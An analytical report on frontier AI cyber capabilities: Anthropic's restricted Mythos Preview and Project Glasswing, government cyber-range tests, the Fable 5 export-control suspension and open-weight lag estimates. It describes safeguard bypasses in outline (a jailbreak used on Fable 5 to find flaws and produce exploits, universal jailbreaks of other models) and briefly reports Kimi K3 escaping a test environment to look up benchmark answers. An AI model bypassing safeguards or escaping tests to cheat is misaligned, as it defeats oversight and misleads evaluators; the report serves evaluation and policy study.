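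A trial of an open-weight model would have to take place before the model's release, but developers usually release a model within days or weeks of finishing it. Trials of today's closed models could partly solve this problem by informing decisions about open-weight models that reach similar ability later. If this diffusion lag is between six months and a year, a trial that takes eight months from first session to publication might finish in time, provided that the organisers prepare beforehand. The result would still be only a rough guide, since people can retrain an open-weight model, combine it with better software or pair it with specialised biological design tools.

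Safeguards also take time to build. METR says recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months, and urges companies to develop them before a trial shows they are needed. Companies may also have to decide whether to add safeguards without a clear result. In the taxonomy of attackers, Zhang quotes Anthropic's warning from February 2026, made after testing Claude Opus 4.6, that ruling out its next capability threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". That threshold concerns help for moderately resourced state programmes, whose scientists would have far more training than the novices in these trials.

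## Claude Mythos and Fable: restricting a new cyber capability

In cybersecurity, testers can have a model attack real software and often learn within hours whether it can break in, whereas a biology trial can take most of a year because people have to do the work by hand. A developer may therefore have strong evidence about a new model's cyber capabilities before deciding who can use it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said it had such evidence about Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at attacking software. It did not plan to release the model generally, and instead gave vetted organisations access through Project Glasswing.

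Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names launch partners such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could also use the model. They were to search for flaws in their own products and in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

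The restriction kept the number of capable people (N in the expression for expected harm) low for a while, giving defenders time to reduce the chance that an attack succeeds (s). Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the benefit of Glasswing as "a window of time" for finding and fixing flaws. The window was worth having only if Mythos Preview was well ahead of the models people could already use and defenders fixed a good share of the flaws before other models caught up.

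### The evidence Anthropic offered

An attacker has to find a flaw in a system and then write an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to make the system do something it should not. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of the model's ability to do both.

The largest improvement was in writing exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had found flaws in part of the Firefox browser, which Mozilla then fixed. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to write exploits for these flaws, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a rerun of the experiment. The target was a test version without some of the browser's usual protections, so these exploits alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer.

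In another test, models tried to crash about 1,000 open-source projects from roughly 7,000 starting points, and Anthropic graded the worst crash on a scale from one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and nothing higher. Mythos Preview reached level five, which means complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets.

Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost Anthropic just under $20,000. An attacker would have to pay for the whole search, since nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed.

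Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find and exploit flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. If this result is typical, the model could enable many more people to carry out serious attacks. But Carlini and colleagues gave no success rate and had no control group, so this anecdote is much weaker evidence of uplift than a trial would be.

Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic paid security contractors to review 198 of the reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases.

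### The UK government's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

These challenges test one skill at a time, so AISI also used cyber ranges. One simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from first exploring it to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, which simulates industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack the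 equipment itself.

The ranges had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model was still making progress when it reached AISI's computing limit, so an attacker with more computing power might get further.

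In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the company range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the company range in 3 of 10, the same as the earlier version of Mythos Preview. Ten attempts are too few to compare the models precisely. By the method used for completion rates in the biology trial, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate from 11% to 60%, and 6 in 10 with a rate from 31% to 83%.

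### Exploiting flaws and finding them

GPT-5.5 was already on general release, and sceptics pointed out that its launch had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, traces part of the disagreement to the existence of two versions of Mythos. Some published comparisons used the early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing members had received the stronger one. Several of the tests were also so easy for both models that they could not reveal a difference.

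Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index and fitted a trend to models' scores since early 2025. The stronger version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If other developers kept to the trend, they would reach the level of Mythos Preview around November 2026, with an interval of July 2026 to May 2027. This gives a rough estimate of how long defenders would have before other developers caught up.

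There was much less evidence of an improvement in finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly published serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching. If an organisation spends five times as much on a search and finds three times as many flaws, its new model may be no better than the old one. Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from the model and how much from the extra spending.

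The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already checked it with several AI tools. Of the five flaws Mythos Preview reported, only one was real, and its severity was low. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, saw no evidence that the model found problems to a "more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Those tools had presumably caught the easier flaws already, so the result probably understates what the model would find in other software.

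Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at writing exploits, and that its advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. This second advantage could still save defenders a lot of work. If each report takes an hour to check, a maintainer spends five hours per real flaw when one report in five is genuine, but an hour and a quarter when four in five are.

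This conclusion fits Anthropic's account of its decision. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to write exploits as one of the main reasons for restricting it. The restriction was therefore mostly about an ability that attackers need more often than defenders do. A maintainer can usually fix a flaw without a working exploit, although an exploit helps prove that the flaw is real.

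### AISLE's small open models

AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and patching flaws, disputed how exclusive the capability was. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported that AISLE had taken flaws described in Anthropic's announcement, isolated the relevant code and given it to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight models detected a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (fragments of text). A flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, was harder to detect. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b explained it fully, but another open model classified the code as safe.

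Readers objected that Mythos Preview had searched whole projects, whereas AISLE had given its models the vulnerable function. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared AISLE's test to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. Fort acknowledges this limitation and adds that the prompts often contained hints and that the models had no tools for running code. He argues that a well-designed system would narrow the search in a similar way before passing code to the model.

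A second objection is that the models raise false alarms. After publication, someone gave one of them the corrected FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. AISLE then tested six models three times each on both versions. The models recognised the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time, but it had raised a false alarm on a different, simpler test.

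Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten contain a serious flaw. A model that flags all ten, along with two-thirds of the sound functions, produces 6,670 reports, of which only one in 667 is genuine. The real rate of false alarms is probably lower, because most code looks less suspicious than a function somebody has just repaired. Even so, recognising a flaw in a given function is only a small part of finding one in a large program.

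AISLE's record with real software is better evidence for its view. Fort reports more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 projects since mid-2025, including all 12 in one security release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) credits AISLE with six of 18 flaws that curl disclosed around June. This record shows that defenders could find serious flaws without Mythos Preview if they had a good system and people who knew how to use it. It does not show that small open models are enough, because AISLE used a range of models, including some of Anthropic's.

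AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and Anthropic has one in the opposite conclusion. But the two companies disagree less than the headlines suggested. AISLE's results are about recognising and analysing flaws, and Fort accepts that writing sophisticated exploits may depend more on frontier models. He thinks that matters less for defence, but attackers need exploits, so it matters more when assessing misuse.

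### How outsiders can check a secret finding

When a company claims to have found thousands of flaws but keeps them secret, outsiders must take much of the claim on trust. Anthropic partly addressed this with a cryptographic commitment, which relies on a hash function, H. The function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, and changing one letter of the document changes the string completely. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, or to find a second document with the same string.

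Suppose that in May Anthropic writes a report about a flaw and publishes only the report's hash. Attackers learn nothing useful from the hash. When the maintainers have fixed the flaw in August, Anthropic publishes the report, and anyone can calculate its hash. If the result matches the hash published in May, Anthropic had exactly that report in May.

Carlini and colleagues published 15 such hashes in April, for flaws and exploits they mentioned but could not describe. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. They acknowledged that readers cannot tell from a hash what is in a file, and that the file could be empty. Until Anthropic publishes the document, the hash is only a way to hold the company to its claim later.

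In May Anthropic began a public ledger of hashes, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers a record that includes the project, the location of the flaw, the severity ratings and the steps for reproducing it. At first the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity ratings once it has told the maintainers, and the project's name once the disclosure period ends. A reader can then check the hash to confirm that Anthropic had the report earlier, and try the steps on the old version of the software to confirm that the flaw was real.

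The ledger also limits cherry-picking, because Anthropic says that it never removes a hash and that it marks withdrawn findings and duplicates. Otherwise, it could commit to 1,000 guesses, quietly delete the wrong ones, and publish the 50 that turned out to be right. Readers can count the failures, but they often can't examine them, because Anthropic doesn't publish the details of findings it withdraws early.

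The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared online, so only someone who saved an old copy of the ledger can confirm them. The ledger also covers about a fifth of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic had counted by November. Outsiders have only the company's total for the other 30,617.

### How many flaws have maintainers fixed?

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks the findings from discovery to repair. It covers only open-source software and includes flaws found by other Claude models as well as by Mythos Preview.

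| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 629 | 1.7% |
| Marked as fixed in the ledger | 217 | 0.6% |

The security company VulnCheck uses the last figure. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the result "a staggering failure" and points out that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November. In the same period, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the rest of the ledger: maintainers had received 4,866 findings not yet marked as fixed,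 Anthropic had yet to report another 193, and the remainder were duplicates or withdrawn.

*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared the two counts of fixes. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have since released a patch, even if they never replied, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". The two methods give very different trends. Anthropic's own count was 421 in September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), so it rose by 208 over the two months in which the ledger gained 15.

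Maintainers had patched only a small part of what they received, 12% by Anthropic's figures and 4% by VulnCheck's. They will probably fix a larger share eventually, since the number of reported findings in the ledger more than doubled after early September and many maintainers had not had long to respond. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing one can help attackers, who may work out the flaw from the change. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn such information into working exploits much faster than the days or weeks a skilled person used to need.

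The main bottleneck is human review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by October. Anthropic now sends some findings straight to projects that ask for them, without an outside check. This gets reports out sooner but shifts the checking to maintainers. In November, curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 such reports and confirmed six as low-severity flaws, with nine still to assess. Outside firms confirm a far higher share, 94%, but they also count duplicates and real bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix.

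Maintainers also tend to rate flaws as less severe than Claude does. Garrity reports that, of the findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high and maintainers 51.3%. In April, the ratings from Anthropic's contractors had mostly matched Claude's. Maintainers know better how people use their software and whether an attacker could reach the faulty part, so their ratings are probably the better guide to severity, though they may have some reason to play down flaws in their own work.

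By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knew of attackers using two of them. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But defenders find flaws first and report them privately to prevent attacks, so a successful project would also produce a low number. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, and he runs a small scanning service himself.

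The public figures also leave out what partners fix in their own products, which may be where Glasswing has helped most. In May Anthropic reported that a recent Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. The window for defenders was probably much more useful to large companies, which can assign engineers to a sudden backlog, than to open-source projects, which may depend on a few volunteers.

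### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the export-control order

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that the two share the same underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, while Fable 5 was available to everyone and used classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers) to block potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could stop their most dangerous output.

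This arrangement makes the safeguards critical. While bypassing a weak model's safeguards gives someone only limited help, a sufficiently broad bypass on Fable 5 could give anyone the capability that Anthropic was reserving for vetted partners.

Three days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees. The company could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reported the shutdown.

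Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be about a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor, already known flaws. It replied that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak, and that defenders used this level of capability every day.

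Anthropic also distinguished between narrow jailbreaks, which unlock certain answers in certain circumstances, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. In thousands of hours of testing before the launch, neither its own staff nor outside testers, including the US government and AISI, found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not think any developer could prevent all jailbreaks. It aimed to make them narrow or expensive and to detect abuse quickly, and kept customers' data for 30 days for that purpose. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, nobody could release a frontier model.

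### Did other models have the same capability?

Anthropic replied with an argument about marginal risk. It said that withdrawing Fable 5 prevents very little if anyone can get the same help from GPT-5.5. That reasoning is sound if GPT-5.5 does give the same help, but the published evidence was Anthropic's own comparison, and Anthropic wanted to make Fable 5 available again. Outsiders could not repeat the comparison because the demonstration it relied on was not public.

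It is quite plausible that other models could find a few simple, known flaws. GPT-5.5 had matched the early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's company range, and AISLE's models had recognised flaws much more serious than the ones Anthropic described. This support is indirect, because neither result involved the demonstration that worried the government.

Accounts of the demonstration also differ. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentions only finding flaws. ITPro reports that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, got past the safeguards and used Fable 5 both to look for flaws and to produce exploits. Anthropic later responded that most of its models could reproduce the exploit and that the work involved no "unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities". The difference matters because Mythos Preview's largest lead over other models was in writing exploits.

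A comparison based on one demonstration also can't show what else the same technique could get a model to do. Suppose a jailbreak reveals three trivial flaws. It may work only for trivial requests, in which case Anthropic is right that it adds almost nothing. Or the researchers may have stopped after three because that was enough to prove their point. To find out, someone would have to try the technique on progressively harder tasks and record where it stops working. Anthropic said it had received no report of a jailbreak that led to a harmful result, but the models had been available for only three days.

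The government published no technical case for its order, so other developers could not tell whether their own models would pass. Anthropic accepted that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process that was set out in law and based on technical facts.

### Lifting the order without a common scale

In late June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved US organisations. It later dropped most of the remaining restrictions, about three weeks after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to general use. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic added a safeguard that stops most attempts to use the Amazon researchers' technique, and acknowledged that the safeguard would also block more harmless requests. It promised the government more early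 access to new models and more information about jailbreaks and misuse.

The episode affected people who had no part in the dispute. An executive at the software-security company Black Duck told ITPro that security chiefs around the world had become wary of relying on a hosted model that could become unavailable overnight. The ability to withdraw a closed model makes it safer to release but less dependable for these users. Another executive argued that a long suspension would hurt the United States because a Chinese company had just launched a similar service.

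Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic said it would develop one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Its distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks covers only breadth, but a narrow jailbreak that produces a working attack on hospital software could do far more damage than a broad one that produces textbook answers. A useful scale would also have to cover how much skill and money the technique takes, how likely the developer is to notice it, and what the same person could do with other models. Because other models' capabilities change, the scale should rate the harm a jailbreak can do separately from how it compares with what those models allow.

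A scale would have required both sides in June to state what they were claiming, and outsiders with access to the demonstration could then have checked those claims. It would not end the arguments, since Claude and the maintainers disagreed about how many of the findings were serious even though software flaws already have a widely used scoring system, CVSS.

### Vetted access at Anthropic and OpenAI

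About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview at first, and Anthropic began to admit more in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). On 6 October, Anthropic replaced this single list with three tiers in its Cyber Verification Program, where security teams apply for the level of access that suits their work. In all three tiers, Anthropic offers its most capable models and blocks fewer cybersecurity requests. Existing Glasswing members moved to a tier called Specialized Access. Experts still regarded repairing bugs as the bottleneck, Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

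OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. It lets individuals verify their identity and companies apply on behalf of their teams. The general public could use OpenAI's main models, and verification mostly reduced the restrictions on cybersecurity work. Glasswing, by contrast, began with a model that the public could not use and with partners whom Anthropic had chosen. The two approaches became more alike after Fable 5, when Anthropic also had a public model with strict safeguards and a less restricted version for vetted users.

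Anthropic's original list was short enough for staff to know every member, but it excluded many capable defenders, including small companies and independent researchers. An application process reaches more of them but is more likely to admit someone who lies about their purpose or later loses control of an account. Verifying applicants' identities mainly makes misuse easier to trace, since it doesn't reveal their intentions. This should deter people who fear prosecution more than it deters foreign intelligence services.

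Axios reported that in late June the government, citing national security concerns, also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview. The government was therefore influencing access to both companies' newest models at the same time, through an order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI.

Vetting also determines who can evaluate a model. AISI's tests in April and May gave the public its best independent evidence about Mythos Preview, and AISI could run them only because Anthropic cooperated. ITPro later reported that Anthropic had not given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

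## Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek: measuring how far open models trail

Restricting a closed model limits access to its capabilities only until somebody publishes weights that can do the same things. This delay is called the diffusion lag, and NTIA had wanted officials to track it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published the first systematic public estimate of the lag for cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

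### How the measurement works

Testers give open and closed models the same tasks under the same limits. They then look for the closed model whose results are closest to the open model's, and subtract one release date from the other:

**lag = release date of the open model − release date of the matching closed model**

If an open model published in mid-June performs like a closed one from mid-February, the lag is four months.

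The tasks have to be hard enough to separate the models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports how the open-weight model performed on a range of tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Claude Mythos Preview 99.5%, which alone would suggest no lag at all. On a test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Claude Mythos Preview 80.1%.

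The method also depends on having a closed model to match. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An open model released in June 2026 with ability halfway between the two would have a measured lag of four or seven months, depending on which one the testers thought was closer. Differences of a month or two between published lags therefore mean very little.

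### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro

AISI's July estimate comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight usually need an expert with more than ten years in the field. The models had five attempts at each task. The second kind is the cyber range, including the 32-step company network that AISI had used to test Mythos Preview.

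| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest closed models on narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Opus 4.5 |
| Lag on narrow tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| Result on the company range | level with Opus 4.5 | below Sonnet 4.5 |
| Lag on the company range | just under 7 months | more than 7 months |
| Cost per narrow task | $6.12 (Opus 4.6: $15.17) | $0.28 (Opus 4.5: $12.50) |
| Cost of a full-length range run | about $46 (Opus 4.6: about $85) | $1.19 (Opus 4.5: about $85) |

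V4-Pro's result on the company range doesn't quite fit the headline figure. The model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier and which was not among the best closed models at cyberattacks even then. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls on a range lacks the hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

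The costs per task cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so they leave out the cost of failed attempts. AISI calculated them from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open models elsewhere. Even so, a 45-fold difference between V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 is too large to be explained by the choice of prices. For the price of one range run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could pay for about 70 with V4-Pro. The extra runs would help much less if V4-Pro failed at the same step every time than if its failures were random.

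Downloading one of these models is easier than running it. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and takes up 1.51 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Few people own a machine that could run it, but anyone can rent one or pay a hosting company unconnected with Z.AI to run the model.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and came to nearly the same estimate. It combined the results of several benchmarks on one scale, on which a gain of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. A gain of that size would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50% to 91%. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 scored close to Opus 4.6, which puts it four months behind. Across all subjects, it scored closest to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which puts it six months behind.

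Two other testers, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep, rated GLM-5.2 on par with leading US models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But their benchmarks covered investigating incidents and finding flaws, whereas CAISI's cyber tests included writing exploits. On the exploit-writing benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The lag is therefore probably shortest for finding flaws and longest for exploiting them.

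It is less clear how much the lag has shrunk since 2025. AISI has not published the tests behind its earlier range of 6 to 10 months, and the July range covers only two open models. The two ranges also overlap slightly.

### Kimi K3, before its weights came out

Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 on its own servers from 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together in the days between and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Unusually, the public had an independent assessment before anyone could download the model.

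K3 reached step 17 of the company range on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Models get credit for each stage of an exploit that they complete. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Those models took full control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 did so in none.

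K3 scored far below the best closed models, but by AISI's method it was between five and six months behind, because Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps on the same range in AISI's earlier tests. The gap in scores was large because the best closed models had improved enormously in April, and K3 had not yet matched that improvement. If the frontier speeds up while the lag in months stays the same, open models fall further behind in ability at any given moment, and then catch up in larger jumps.

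The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's output, may explain why K3 was weak at exploits. A closed model that refuses to write exploits produces few examples to learn from. If this is right, refusals slow copying as well as misuse. Graphistry, by contrast, had suggested that Z.AI narrowed the gap by distilling GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.AI did not respond to Axios's request for comment.

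### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

Moonshot soon overcame K3's weakness. On 23 October it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on the later stages of training. On 8 December AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. AISI called it the first open-weight model to reach that level and concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July.

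| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: a small company network, attacked from inside | 3 of 10 attempts; step 20 of 23 on average | 2 of 10 attempts; step 19 on average |
| Doing Life Advanced: the attacker starts outside, and the machines are better protected | 1 of 10 attempts | 0 of 10 attempts; step 21 at best |
| Zero Energy: a network with no known weakness | 0 of 12 attempts | 0 of 12 attempts |

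Faisal (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the comparison and used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it.

#### Which dates to subtract

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October and committed to releasing the weights by 4 November, so the lag depends on which of the two counts as the release. The starting date is also debatable, because Epoch AI considered Mythos 5 only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cybersecurity benchmarks. If Mythos Preview could have done about as well on the new ranges, closed models had reached this level by 7 April.

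| Closed model | To K3.1 Pro's launch, 23 October | To the deadline for its weights, 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, 9 June | 136 days (4.5 months) | 148 days (4.9 months) |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | 199 days (6.5 months) | 211 days (6.9 months) |

Switching from the launch date to the date the weights were released adds 12 days, and switching to the earlier closed model adds 63. The choice of closed model therefore matters much more here. All four answers fall within AISI's range of 4 to 7 months.

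For misuse, the date the weights are published is usually the right one to use, because until then the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. The interval between the two dates is also the only time when outsiders can test a model while its developer can still withhold the weights. That interval has been short, with Z.AI's subscribers getting GLM-5.2 three days before the weights appeared and the plan for K3 allowing 11 days. Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

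#### Three successes in ten against two

K3.1 Pro did slightly better than Mythos 5 on the first range, but with three successes in ten its true success rate could again be anywhere from 11% to 60%. For two in ten, the method from the biology trial gives

**(0.2 + 0.192 ± 0.314) / 1.384**

or 6% to 51%. The difference between the models is 10 percentage points in K3.1 Pro's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −26 to +44. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 20%, AISI would need about 290 attempts with each model.

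A small sample makes it easier to declare a match. By the same calculation, three successes in ten are statistically compatible with both none in ten and seven in ten. If AISI had looked only at completed attacks, it could have matched K3.1 Pro with closed models of very different abilities and release dates. The average number of steps is better evidence because every attempt contributes to it, and on that measure the two models were one step apart. The results on the other two ranges also suggest that the models are close. "Comparable" is a fair description, but the lag estimated from it could easily be wrong by a couple of months.

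Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. An attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts. If those cost the same, each success would cost about $140 when one in every three or four attempts succeeds, and $420 when one in ten does. These are still trivial sums for a criminal group that expects a ransom.

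### What the tests leave out

Like AISI's older ranges, the new ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Both versions of Doing Life contained a route that AISI had planted. The simulated companies kept everything on their own premises, whereas many real ones use cloud services. These simplifications limit how well the tests represent real attacks, but they affect the estimated lag less because the open and closed models faced the same conditions. They could still affect that estimate if one model were stealthier than the other.

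The estimate also applies only to the skills tested. The December ranges did not measure exploit writing, in which K3 had been furthest behind. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields, and no comparable series of measurements exists for biology. CAISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind in cybersecurity and six months behind overall, so a single model's lag can depend on what is measured.

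AISI did not put special effort into elicitation in July, so it thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly. People who download a model can train it further for hacking and write better software around it, as OpenAI's testers tried to do with gpt-oss. Closed models also improve with better tools, but outsiders can't retrain them freely. The lag estimated from models as released is therefore likely to be somewhat longer than the real lag for a determined attacker.

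Cheating can push scores the other way. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 escaped from a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. AISI ran its December tests without an internet connection, so K3.1 Pro could not have looked up answers online during them.

### Refusals

AISI and CAISI switched off safeguards on closed models to compare what models can do. The public can't do that, so for an attacker without special access, the more relevant comparison is between what an open model can do and what closed models do with their safeguards on.

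The safety nonprofit SaferAI tried to compare GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. By that comparison, GLM-5.2 was more useful to an attacker than Opus 4.7 from the day it came out, so there was no lag. Attackers can get past refusals on closed models too. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, but Google and xAI can repair those models.

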